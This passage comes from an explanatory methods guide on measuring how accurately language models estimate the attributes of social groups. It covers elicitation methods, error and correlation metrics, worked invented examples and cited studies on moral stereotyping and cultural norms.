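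The argument works only if the criteria are independent. In the drug example, arrests, convictions and prison numbers would all agree because they all begin with the same police searches. A similar problem arises in countries without a free press, where the government may both publish the statistics and shape much of the text the model learned from. Agreement between the model and the official poverty rate would then be weak evidence that either is correct, and a household survey by an outside organization would be better evidence than another ministry's figures.

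## Getting a model to state what it believes about a group

Psychologists find out what people believe about a group by asking them for estimates. Researchers can do the same with a language model, but they can also have the model answer as a member of the group, read the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, or count what appears in the stories it writes. A model that does well with one method can do worse than blind guessing with another.

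### Five ways to ask the same question

Suppose a researcher wants to test a model's beliefs about how religious Indonesians are. The criterion is a survey in which Indonesian adults said how important religion is in their lives. The prompts might look like this:

| Method | Sample prompt | What the researcher records |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the average | "What percentage of Indonesian adults say religion is very important in their lives? Give one number." | The number |
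| Estimate of the distribution | "A survey asked Indonesian adults how important religion is in their lives. What percentage chose each answer: very, rather, not very, not at all important? The numbers must add up to 100." | Four percentages |
| Answer in persona | "You are an adult living in Indonesia. How important is religion in your life: very, rather, not very or not at all important? Choose one." | The share of each answer over many runs |
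| Token probabilities | The persona prompt with the answers lettered A to D, ending in "Answer:" | The probability of each letter coming next |
| Profiles or stories | "Write a short description of an adult living in Indonesia." | The share of many descriptions in which religion is important to the person |

The first two methods are forms of direct estimation, and they most closely resemble asking a person to state a stereotype. If the attribute is a quantity, such as weekly working hours, you would ask for a mean instead of a percentage in the first prompt.

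In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic. They compared these estimates with members' own ratings of the 120 comments. One answer from a GPT model was more accurate than one person's guess for all three groups. For women, it was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. However, people were better than most models at judging how men and non-binary people would differ over particular comments. In a second dataset, the tested model's error grew as the groups became narrower and was generally larger for smaller racial groups.

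Answering in persona is more like acting. If a Canadian filled in a questionnaire as an Indonesian would, the answers would depend on both the Canadian's beliefs about Indonesians and how the Canadian plays a role. Token probabilities have no human equivalent. As a model writes, it gives every possible next token a probability. Where the developer allows it, a researcher can read these probabilities instead of running the prompt hundreds of times.

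Profiles and stories show which beliefs a model uses when nobody asks for a figure. This matters if Bian and Cimpian are right that people can know the statistics and hardly use them. But counts of what the descriptions mention are hard to compare with a criterion, because writers leave out much of what they take for granted. If 40 of 100 descriptions of Indonesians mention prayer, that doesn't mean the model estimates that 40 percent of Indonesians pray. It helps to ask for profiles with fixed entries, such as age, job and how often the person prays, and to count those.

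### Describing a group or simulating its members

Models usually describe a group more accurately than they simulate its members. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, illustrated this by telling models how biased a coin was and asking for a flip. The models could state the right odds or write out a plausible series of 30 flips, but the probabilities they assigned to the tokens for heads and tails were far from the coin's actual odds.

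The same thing happened with surveys. Meister and colleagues measured error as the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the real distribution. GPT-4's error was 0.23 when it stated percentages, 0.28 when it wrote out 30 answers, and 0.55 when the researchers used token probabilities. Giving every option an equal share would have produced an error of 0.36. On the American questions, people who tried the same task had an error of 0.25, and GPT-4's stated percentages had an error of 0.20.

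In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found the same gap when they tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on economic games and personality questionnaires. Most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated a distribution than when the researchers built one from simulated individuals. Models trained specifically on records of human behaviour tended to be more accurate when simulating individuals. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second on simulation and last on stated distributions, so the choice of method can determine which model appears most accurate.

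In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared two ways of getting a model's beliefs about political groups. They took 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults, and divided respondents into 20 groups by ideology (five levels), gender (men and women) and race (white and non-white). For each of the 1,680 combinations of group and question, they asked GPT-4o-mini for the group's distribution of answers, and also asked it 20 times to answer as a random member of the group. Both prompts asked for a one-sentence justification.

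| Metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Error in the group's average answer, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Stated distribution closer in 73% of cases, by 0.104 on average |
| Normalized earth mover's distance | How much of the distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the real one | Stated distribution closer in 77% of cases, by 0.107 on average |
| Standard deviation difference | Error in how much answers vary | Simulated individuals varied far too little |

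The accuracy of the stated distributions depended more on ideology than on race or gender. The mean difference averaged 0.147. Compared with moderates, it was 0.065 higher for very conservative people and 0.046 higher for conservatives, but only 0.013 higher for very liberal people and 0.008 higher for liberals. Race and gender made almost no difference to this error, although "non-white" combines groups whose opinions differ widely. *SimBench* (2025) also found that specifying people's politics in a prompt reduced models' accuracy more than specifying their age or gender. Specifying how religious people were reduced it the most.

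Errors in the stated distributions were also fairly predictable. Gong and colleagues used only the group and the topic to predict the earth mover's distance on held-out questions, and could explain about half of its variation. For simulated individuals, the same approach did worse than always guessing the average error. A researcher who asks for distributions can therefore learn where a model is likely to be wrong, at least for groups and topics like those already tested.

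GPT-4o-mini is a small and now old model, and the survey data came out before its training ended. If its training data included summaries of the results, they would probably have helped it more with stating percentages than with answering as individual people. But contamination is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting answers from ten open models and included the 2025 German election, which was too recent for the results to be in the training data. Asking for probabilities again matched the real groups best, although the models stated probabilities for one described voter at a time, and the researchers then averaged them by group.

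### What a persona answer leaves out

A model may hold information about a group that barely affects its answers when it plays a member of that group. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) looked for such information inside Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, using 169 groups that each combine two attributes, such as age and party. For each pair of groups defined by the same two attributes, Robbani measured how differently they had answered Pew Research Center surveys and how far apart they were in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

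The two sets of distances matched fairly well. At the best locations, the correlation reached about .63 after a correction for picking the best of more than a thousand locations. Race was the weakest attribute, and for combinations of race and religion the corrected correlation was only .21 to .32. At the best location for these groups, it ranged from .16 to .45 depending on how the prompt described them.

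Very little of this reached the answers. Robbani compared the model's answers for the right group with its answers after swapping the whole demographic identity in the prompt. Naming the right group brought the predictions closer to that group's real answers by only about 0.004, which is less than 2 percent of the total error of about 0.37. In a version of the model trained to follow instructions, the reduction was 3.9 percent. These are net figures, so the answers may have moved more, but in directions that did not help. In one example, the real gap between people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 was 11 points, but changing the persona moved the answer by only 1.7 points.

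If a model gives nearly the same answers when it responds as a young American and as an old one, it may believe that the two groups are alike, or it may have information about how they differ but not use it in this task. Persona answers alone cannot distinguish these cases, so they are weak evidence of what the model believes, though they are good evidence of how it will behave as a simulated respondent.

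Reading a language model's activations cannot replace asking it, however. Robbani trained a simple statistical model to predict each group's answers from the activations, and its predictions were 21 to 31 percent closer to the survey results than the language model's own answers. But they were little help in identifying which groups would score higher on any one question. Predicting the average of the other groups' real answers worked better. A test of accuracy needs estimates for single questions, and the information in the activations was too imprecise for that, although it was roughly right over hundreds of questions.

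Robbani used only token probabilities to measure the model's answers, the method that did worst for Meister and colleagues, and tested a model far behind current ones. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found the opposite error in other models, whose persona answers depended on group membership much more than real people's answers do. Persona answers can therefore make it seem that a model underestimates or overestimates the differences between groups.

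### How to put a persona into the prompt

Researchers who do use personas have to decide how to describe them. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared nine formats in five open models, combining three ways of assigning the role with three ways of indicating the group. They assigned the role by writing "You are a Hispanic woman", by writing "Think of a Hispanic woman", or by continuing an interview in which the person had already given these details. They indicated the group with a plain description, with labelled categories such as race and gender, or only with a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia".

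In one task, the models wrote self-descriptions for 15 combinations of race and gender. Lutz and colleagues counted the words that appeared significantly more often for a group than for white or male personas, such as "resilience" for Black personas, "heritage" for most non-white ones and "faith" for Middle Eastern ones. The interview format and surnames produced the fewest such words in every model. When the prompt said "Think of" and described the person as Hispanic, one model wrote 99 percent of its self-descriptions in a language other than English, compared with none in the interview format.

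Lutz and colleagues recommend interviews and see promise in surnames, because both make the output less stereotyped. But a description with fewer distinctive words is not necessarily more accurate. A surname may also fail to convey the group. One model described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a name meant to suggest a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris. Another task compared models' answers to 100 survey questions with real answers. The interview format reduced the best model's error from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt stated the group outright, but not when it gave only a surname. This supports using interviews, but gives no reason to expect more accurate answers from surnames.

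The way a prompt indicates a group can matter more than which group it is. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) had models including GPT-5.2 advise users on health, pay and the law. They indicated the user's race with a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label, and measured how each changed the advice. The changes for Black and white users correlated at .98 when both were indicated by the same kind of cue, but the changes for users of the same race correlated at only .66 across different kinds of cue.

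Although this experiment concerned how models treat users, not what they believe about groups, it shows that tests with names and tests with labels may measure different things. In a test of accuracy, the prompt should describe the group in the same terms as the criterion. If the survey covered "adults living in Indonesia", a prompt about someone called Budi is a poor match.

### Refusals and hedges are missing data

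Models sometimes decline to generalize about a group, and they decline more often for some groups than others. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B more often refused to complete a survey about abortion when the persona was young, less educated, more religious or non-white. The other models in the study never refused. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that refusal rates varied with the nationality, gender and religion in the prompt. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that tests that discard refusals before scoring can miss such differences completely.

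Suppose a researcher runs a persona prompt 100 times and gets 60 answers, 45 of which say religion is "very important", and 40 refusals. The share is 75 percent of the answers given, but it could be anywhere from 45 to 85 percent if the model had answered every time. If another group has no refusals and a share of 70 percent, the researcher can't tell which group the model portrays as more religious.

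Evasive replies count as missing data too. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) calls them "soft refusals" and reports a hand check of its automatic refusal detection on 504 responses. By one reviewer's count, a keyword search missed 3 of 171 refusals and raised no false alarms. A hedged reply with a number, such as "Indonesia is very diverse, but probably about 95 percent", is an answer. If the reply has no number, the researcher can ask once more, with the same wording for every group: "Please give your best estimate, even if it is uncertain." If the model still refuses, the refusal shows how the developer trained it to behave, but the model may still have a belief.

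### Wording, option order and language

Small changes to a question can change a model's answer. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) used 6 to 20 wordings for each World Values Survey question, because the results sometimes changed with the capital letter in "God" or the spelling of "organization". Models also preferred "somewhat important" to "moderately important", and could not reliably spread probabilities over a 10-point scale. But in *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), rewording a general instruction telling models to answer consistently made little difference.

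The order and labels of the options also affect the answers. Ahnert and colleagues reversed the options and replaced their full text with letters, then checked whether the answers stayed the same. In the larger models, agreement (where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement) was .27 for the standard way of reading token probabilities, .60 for stated distributions and .74 when the model had to choose one option. Stated distributions matched real groups best but were not the most stable, so a researcher who uses them should still ask each question with the options in both orders. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to models, can reverse the options automatically, and can also remove "don't know" or add a middle option.

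Using many wordings reduces error more than repeating one wording many times. Suppose a researcher runs each of *m* wordings *n* times. If *b* is the error that all wordings share, *w* the variance between wordings and *r* the variance between runs of the same wording, the expected squared error of the average is *b*² + *w*/*m* + *r*/(*mn*). For example, if the standard deviation is 6 points between wordings and 2 points between runs, *w* is 36 and *r* is 4. Running one wording 100 times then leaves a random error of about 6 points, while running ten wordings once each reduces it to 2 points, and twenty to 1.4.

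Ten wordings are therefore a reasonable default for direct estimates, and a pilot test can show whether a particular model needs more. Adding wordings doesn't remove *b*, which the accuracy test is meant to find. Amin and colleagues found that repeated answers from the same model improved accuracy only modestly. Persona prompts need many more runs because each run yields a single choice instead of a percentage.

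A model can write alternative wordings of a survey question, but the prompt must include the answer options. When *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol only the incomplete opening of one survey question, the model misread the question and wrote five versions that did not fit the original options.

Researchers should also ask about all groups in one language, because the language of the prompt can affect the answers more than the group does, as Niszczota and colleagues found when they simulated Americans and Koreans. If Indonesians will use the model in Indonesian, it makes sense to repeat the whole test in Indonesian and report those results separately, since an average would not describe the model's answers in either language.

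Many current models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, but this does not reliably help. Amin and colleagues found that reasoning could shift a model from estimating how many people would call a comment toxic to judging for itself whether the comment was toxic. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), reasoning made simulated answers less varied. The reasoning setting should be the same for every group.

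### A short protocol

1. Take the population, year and answer options from the criterion, and write the question to match them.
2. Ask for the whole distribution if the criterion has answer options. Otherwise, ask for a percentage or a mean.
3. Prepare ten wordings in one language, check that the options still fit each of them, and use the same ten for every group.
4. Run each wording in a new conversation, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. If there are options, run it again with their order reversed.
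5. Record the model's exact version and settings, and keep them the same throughout.
6. Sort the replies into estimates, hedges without a number and refusals. Follow up once on the last two, and report how many remain for each group.
7. Average the estimates for each group, and report how much they varied between wordings.
8. To learn how the model portrays the group when nobody asks for figures, run personas or profiles as a separate test. Indicate the group in at least two ways, and do not combine the results with the direct estimates.

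## Measuring how far the model's estimates are from the truth

A researcher can calculate a model's error for each group by subtracting the true figure from the model's average estimate. Combining the errors for many groups into one number is harder because every method loses some information, so the same model can score perfectly on one measure and very badly on another.

Four measures cover most needs. In the formulas, *d* is the error for one group on one attribute, *G* is the number of groups, and *s* is the standard deviation within a group:

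| Measure | Formula | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Mean signed error | Σ*d* / *G* | Whether estimates are too high or too low on the whole |
| Mean absolute error | Σ(size of *d*, ignoring its sign) / *G* | How far off a typical estimate is |
| Standardized discrepancy | *d* / *s* | Comparing errors on different scales |
| Euclidean distance | √(Σ*d*²), summed over attributes | How far off the model is about one group overall |

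### Five groups and three models

Take an invented case. Five groups have answered a survey question on a scale from 1 to 5, and the standard deviation within every group is 1. Three models have estimated each group's average. The errors are in brackets:

| Group | True average | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.1 (+0.1) | 4.0 (+1.0) | 2.4 (−0.6) |
| B | 3.2 | 3.2 (0) | 3.6 (+0.4) | 2.8 (−0.4) |
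| C | 3.6 | 3.3 (−0.3) | 4.2 (+0.6) | 3.6 (0) |
| D | 4.0 | 3.4 (−0.6) | 3.0 (−1.0) | 4.4 (+0.4) |
| E | 4.2 | 3.5 (−0.7) | 3.2 (−1.0) | 4.8 (+0.6) |
| Mean signed error | | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Model 1 has the worst mean signed error of the three models. Models 2 and 3 both have a perfect score of zero because their overestimates cancel their underestimates, even though Model 2 is wrong by a full point about three of the five groups.

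Mean absolute error avoids this problem and puts Model 1 first, but it does not show that Model 1's estimates are mostly too low or that its errors are concentrated in two groups. By Jussim's cut-offs, Model 1 is accurate about A and B, partly accurate about C, and inaccurate about D and E. Its average error of 0.34 falls in the middle band, which describes only one of the five groups. If the training text contained little about D and E, the average would hide the errors the researcher was looking for. It is therefore best to publish the error for every group and use the averages only as a summary.

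A small average error doesn't show that a model captures how the groups differ, either. Suppose a fourth model answered 3.6, the overall average, for every group. Its mean absolute error would be 0.40, the same as Model 3's, even though it shows no differences between the groups and Model 3 exaggerates them. Researchers should always calculate the error of a constant guess, because it can be very small when the true averages are close together.

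Squaring the errors shows how much of the inaccuracy is common to all groups. The mean squared error equals the square of the mean signed error plus the variance of the errors around that mean. For Model 1, that is 0.19 = 0.09 + 0.10, so raising every estimate by 0.30 would remove nearly half of its squared error. For Models 2 and 3, shifting every estimate by the same amount would not reduce the squared error.

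Real models show both kinds of error. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) had two small open models answer a moral questionnaire as people from different countries. Mistral 7B's answers were shifted away from the human ones whichever country the prompt named, which a mean signed error would detect. Llama 3.1 8B made the countries' answers too similar, which can leave a mean signed error of zero.

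If a model estimates a whole distribution of answers, its signed errors across the options add up to zero, because both sets of percentages add up to 100. Suppose the true shares are 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent and the model gives 60, 25, 10 and 5. The errors are +10, −5, −5 and 0. Half the sum of their sizes is 10 percent, which is the share of the model's answers that would have to move to another option to match the true shares. Meister and colleagues measured error this way.

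The error for each group is also uncertain. If the survey had 100 respondents per group, the standard error of each true average is 0.10. If the model's estimate varies about as much between sets of wordings, the standard error of the difference between them is √(0.10² + 0.10²), or 0.14. Model 1's measured error about group D is −0.6, so the true error could be anywhere from about −0.9 to −0.3 (two standard errors either way). We therefore can't tell from these data whether the estimate is inaccurate or partly accurate.

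### Errors in standard deviations

Whether an error of 0.3 is large depends on how much answers vary within the group. It is large if nearly everyone answers 3 or 4, but modest if answers range from 1 to 5. Dividing each error by the standard deviation within the group makes errors comparable across questions, so a researcher can average errors about working hours with errors about religious belief. In the invented case, the standard deviation is 1, so the raw and standardized errors are the same. If it were 0.5, every standardized error would double, and Model 1 would be inaccurate about group C as well.

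The standard deviation should come from the survey, not from the model's own answers. Models often underestimate the variation within a group, and dividing by a standard deviation that is too small would exaggerate their errors about the average.

Standardizing can also make equal errors look different across groups. Suppose a model's estimates of two groups' averages are each off by 0.3 points, and the groups have standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.2. Dividing each error by the group's own standard deviation gives standardized errors of 0.50 and 0.25. A researcher who wants to know which groups the model gets wrong should divide every group's error by the same pooled standard deviation, and report the raw errors too.

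For percentages, the usual standardized error is Cohen's *h*, calculated as *h* = 2 arcsin √*p̂* − 2 arcsin √*p*, where *p̂* is the estimated share and *p* is the true share. The formula gives more weight to errors near 0 and 100 percent, where a few points matter more. If the true figure is 3 percent and the estimate is 12 percent, *h* is 0.36. If they are 50 and 59 percent, *h* is 0.18, even though both errors are 9 points and fall within the fixed 10-point limit.

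### Several attributes at once

Euclidean distance measures how far a model's scores for a group on several attributes are from the real scores, treating each set of scores as a point in space. It can show, for example, whether a model describes Moroccans less accurately than Canadians when each group has six scores.

The Euclidean distance between a model's estimates and the true values does not distinguish praise from disparagement, or many small errors from one large one. Suppose a model overestimates one country by 0.2 on each of six attributes and underestimates another by 0.2 on each. Both distances are 0.2 × √6, or about 0.49. A third country has the same distance if the model is wrong by 0.49 on one attribute and exactly right on the other five.

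Distances also grow with the number of attributes, so they should be divided by the square root of that number before a study with twelve attributes is compared with one that used six. If several attributes measure nearly the same thing, one misjudgement counts several times. Sampling error also makes distances larger on average. With six attributes, a standard deviation of 1 and 100 respondents, even a model that gave every true average exactly would be at a distance of about 0.24 from the survey averages.

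### The moral values of 48 countries

The largest test of this kind is *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, which Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026. They compared models' estimates with the answers that 90,802 people in 48 countries gave to a questionnaire about six moral values.

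People rate the questionnaire's 36 statements from 1 to 5. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* explains that Care is about avoiding harm to others, Equality is about equal treatment and equal outcomes, and Proportionality is about rewards that match merit. Loyalty is about cooperating with one's own group, Authority is about deference to legitimate leaders and tradition, and Purity is about avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination.

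*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would rate each statement, repeating every question ten times. One full round is 48 × 36 × 10, or 17,280 answers, and they collected 103,680, six times as many. They also tested Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro. They reweighted the human answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes.

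Psychologists use much the same design with people. In *Accuracy of consensual stereotypes in moral foundations*, Niazi, Inam and Akhtar (2020) had 150 men and 150 women in Pakistan fill in an older version of the questionnaire twice, once as themselves and once as a typical member of the other sex.

The models overestimated the moral concern of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated that of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Among individual values, they put Care and Authority too high in Western countries, and Equality and Purity too low in most countries, especially less Western ones. The Euclidean distance over all six values was largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Dolan gives the direction of these errors but not their size in points, so we cannot sort them into Jussim's bands.

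Two follow-up tests gave the same result. In the first, the researchers used new surveys from nine countries and questioned the models in local languages, such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. The models still underestimated people outside the West, so English was not the cause. In the second, the researchers used a different theory, Morality-as-Cooperation, which divides morality into seven ways of cooperating, including family values, reciprocity and bravery. With data from 63 countries in 29 languages, the errors were again very large for non-Western populations.

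This makes it unlikely that the pattern is a quirk of one questionnaire or one language. The pattern could still partly reflect response style, because a tendency among people in a country to choose high ratings would raise the country's scores on all six values. A model whose estimates didn't account for this tendency would be wrong about people's answers, but not necessarily about their values. Using a different theory of morality would not remove this problem if people still had to give ratings.

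The criterion has other possible flaws. The main sample was online, and adjusting for age and sex doesn't correct for education. The older moral questionnaire also worked poorly outside the West. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review, notes that its five-value structure did not hold up in a study of 27 countries, although the newer six-value version did better in 19 countries.

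Some of the values are easier to check against a second source than others. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) used three 2026 models to sort items from the World Values Survey by the moral value they express, and kept 88 of 239. Across 15 countries, the resulting scores for Purity, Loyalty and Authority closely matched those from the moral questionnaire, with rank correlations of at least .84. The scores for the other values correlated weakly or negatively, possibly because the World Values Survey has few good questions about them. Even so, the second survey supports the questionnaire scores used to find that models underestimate Purity, but not those used to find that they overestimate Care.

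Atari suspects that the causes are the balance of the training text and the later training that makes chatbots polite, which often relies on Western reviewers. He also told Dolan that estimates may be more accurate for countries with a freer press, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. But these countries are also rich and Western, so press freedom may not be the reason. The direction of the errors also doesn't prove that the models are biased against non-Western people, because a model that makes all countries too similar, as Model 1 does with its five groups, would also overestimate low scorers and underestimate high ones.

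The GPT models in the study date from 2022 to 2024. Current models are several generations newer, and their errors may be smaller or follow another pattern. Anyone who repeats the test should keep hints out of the prompt, because a model given hints can have a small error even if it has little information about the group in question. In *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, which covered 125 countries, accuracy depended almost entirely on a single number that the researchers supplied, not on detailed knowledge of each country.

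According to UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail concludes that social scientists should not replace human participants with language models. The results support that advice for moral surveys outside the West, at least with this generation of models, because the errors were largest there, where researchers would most like a cheap substitute for fieldwork.

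### Profiles of imaginary Americans

The same subtraction works on text the model wrote without being asked for an estimate. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 for 200-word descriptions of people. They gave the model either a name or a label such as "Hispanic man", and asked it to finish with a list of attributes, including politics, religion and sexual orientation. They then counted how often each attribute appeared and compared the shares with American survey data, calling the gap "deviation bias".

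Some of the gaps were very large. GPT-4o-mini described 499 of 500 people with men's names as liberal, while the reported *h* of 1.98 implies a real share of about 26 percent. The same calculation puts the real share of politically neutral men at about 42 percent, but the model described none of the 500 that way, so it was not just picking the most common answer every time. It also described 89 percent of the women as bisexual.

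Like persona answers, profiles are weak evidence of the model's estimates. If asked directly what share of American women are bisexual, GPT-4o-mini would surely give a much lower figure than its profiles suggest. The profiles measure how the model portrays people when it has to choose one answer, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have influenced that choice by listing "bisexual" as one of three options.

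Wang and colleagues score each model by the share of comparisons in which the gap between its estimate and the true figure is statistically significant. This score doesn't measure the size of the errors, and generating more texts can raise it without any change in the model's behaviour. For example, GPT-4o-mini never made the person Hindu in 500 texts about men, when the true figure was about 1 percent, and this gap was significant. It made exactly the same error in 50 texts about people whose sex the prompt left open, but with so few texts the gap was not significant.

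The score can also be low even when an error is very large. When the prompt gave a label instead of a name, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.889 for politics but only 0.292 for religion (higher means more bias). Yet it made 98 percent of the Asian people it described Buddhist, one of the largest errors in the study (*h* = 2.66). Most of the religion comparisons concerned small faiths, for which 50 texts can rarely show a significant gap, and these comparisons lowered the score.

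Working backwards from *h* also helps check the criterion. The published values imply that about 1 percent of Asian Americans are Buddhist and 6 percent are Jewish, and somebody seems to have swapped the two figures. Correcting this would only reduce the *h* for Buddhists to about 2.4, so the conclusion would stand.

When the prompt gave a "White" name, all four models made 72 to 82 percent of the people Jewish, and Llama 3.1 70B made 24 percent of them rabbis. This probably reflects a different mismatch, between the names and the population used for comparison. The study used the five names most specific to white babies in New York City for men, for women and for the general population, and many of these names probably come from the city's Orthodox Jewish families. If so, the models associated the names with the right group, and the error lies in comparing the profiles with white Americans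 as a whole. When the prompt said "White" instead of giving a name, GPT-4o-mini made everyone Christian, an error in the opposite direction.

### Imaginary friends

In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (October 2026), Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues applied a mean signed error to the friends that models choose for people, rather than to stated beliefs. They took 100 respondents from an American election survey and described each one to a model by age, gender, race, education, state, religion and 2020 vote. The model then chose which of the other 99 the person would befriend. The researchers generated 1,000 networks using five open models and various prompts.

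The survey had asked respondents how many of their friends or family were Democrats and how many were Republicans, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Tonin and colleagues converted the share of each party among a person's generated friends to the same scale and subtracted the survey answer. The table shows the average errors in two of the setups. In the first, Llama 3.1 70B chose from lists of 25 candidates, and in the second, Mistral 7B judged one candidate at a time:

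| People who voted | Llama: Democratic friends | Llama: Republican friends | Mistral: Democratic friends | Mistral: Republican friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | +1.49 | −1.12 | −0.51 | −0.12 |
| Republican | −1.44 | +1.74 | +0.53 | −1.27 |
| Other or not at all | −0.46 | −0.55 | +0.32 | −0.36 |

Llama 3.1 70B gave people far too many friends from their own party and too few from the other. For people who voted for one of the two parties, it was off by more than a point in each of the four cells. These errors cancel out when averaged over all 100 people, leaving a signed error within 0.05 of zero for both parties. A researcher who looked only at the overall figure would conclude that the model reproduces Americans' political surroundings almost perfectly. Calculating the signed error separately for each group reveals the problem, which is the same as Model 3's but in real data.

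The absolute group errors average about 1.2 points for Llama and 0.5 for Mistral, but Mistral did not represent friendship more accurately. In this setup it made nearly everyone friends with everyone else, so each person's friends had the same mix of politics as the whole sample. Like the constant guess of 3.6, this keeps the errors moderate without distinguishing between people. None of Mistral's networks had a structure within the range of real friendship networks.

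Some of Llama's error may come from the measurement. The conversion puts any share up to 20 percent in the lowest category, which the survey labels "none of them". A Democrat with one Republican among eight friends would count as having none, though a real person would probably not answer "none". The survey also asked about family, whom people don't choose, whereas the models chose only friends. But the scale also limits how large an error can be. Llama's −1.12 is the lowest value possible for these Democrats, because it put all of them in the lowest category.

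Error estimates for smaller groups need more caution. Across the five models, Tonin and colleagues found that the networks gave atheists too many Democratic friends and Hispanic people too few, but the sample had only 8 atheists and 12 Hispanic people. If the individual errors have a standard deviation of 1, the average for 8 people has a standard error of 0.35. The researchers ran each setup ten times, which reduces the effect of randomness in the model's choices but not the uncertainty from the small sample, because every run uses the same 8 atheists.

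## Measuring whether the model puts groups in the right order

Someone who wants to know whether Poles or Swedes go to church more often needs the two estimates in the right order, even if both are too high. Psychologists measure order with two kinds of correlation, which can give very different results for the same model.

The model's estimates form a table with a row for each group and a column for each attribute. The correlation across groups uses one column, such as churchgoing in thirty countries, and shows whether the estimates tend to be higher for countries where people go to church more. The correlation across attributes, or profile correlation, uses one row, such as thirty estimates about Poles, and shows whether the estimates tend to be higher for attributes that are more common among Poles. Researchers who study how people judge individuals use both. *Accuracy in Judging Others'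 Personalities* calls them trait accuracy (is Anna more agreeable than Ben?) and profile accuracy (is Anna more agreeable than she is outgoing?).

### The five groups in order

The invented case of five groups and three models has only one attribute, so only the correlation across groups applies. Spearman's version replaces every number with its rank. If *d* is the difference between a group's true rank and its estimated rank, and *n* is the number of groups, the correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)). Here are the ranks, with 1 for the lowest average:

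| Group | True rank | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Spearman's correlation | | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

For Model 2, the squared differences are 9, 1, 4, 9 and 9, which add up to 32, so the correlation is 1 − 192/120, or −0.6. But the average of its estimates for the five groups is exactly right, and they vary as much as the true figures do. A researcher who checked only the average and the spread would miss that the model has the order mostly backwards. Models 1 and 3 have perfect correlations even though both are off by more than half a point for some groups.

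The ordinary (Pearson) correlation also reflects the size of the gaps between groups. It gives .99, −.69 and 1.0, so the choice between the two correlations hardly matters here. Spearman's correlation is safer when one extreme group could dominate the result. If a model gives several groups the same number, the shortcut formula is no longer exact, and the researcher should calculate a Pearson correlation on the ranks instead.

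Five groups are too few to prove much. They have 120 possible orders, and 21 of these give a correlation of −0.6 or lower, so random guessing would do at least as badly as Model 2 about one time in six. A perfect score is better evidence, since guessing produces it only once in 120 tries. The survey's order may also be wrong. With 100 respondents per group, there is an 8 percent chance that A comes out above B in the survey, and the same chance that D comes out above E. A model that ranked the groups by their true averages would therefore miss a perfect score about 15 percent of the time.

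Comparing more groups makes it much easier to distinguish a real correlation from chance. To be significant at the 5 percent level, a Pearson correlation has to exceed about .88 with 5 groups, .44 with 20 and .21 with 90. These thresholds assume that the groups are independent, which neighbouring countries with a shared language and religion are not.

### Knowing what people in general are like

Profile correlations are usually much higher than correlations across groups. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, calculated both from the same estimates. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated how appropriate 150 scenarios were, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park. Four models estimated the average rating of each scenario in each society:

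| Model | Across scenarios, within one society | Across societies, for one scenario |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | .86 | .27 |
| GPT-5.4 | .83 | .24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .83 | .23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .87 | .33 |

A model that gave the same 150 ratings for every society could do well in the middle column, because people in most places agree about which behaviour is rude. It would fail in the last column, which measures whether a model's ratings reflect differences between societies, such as those between Egyptians and Danes.

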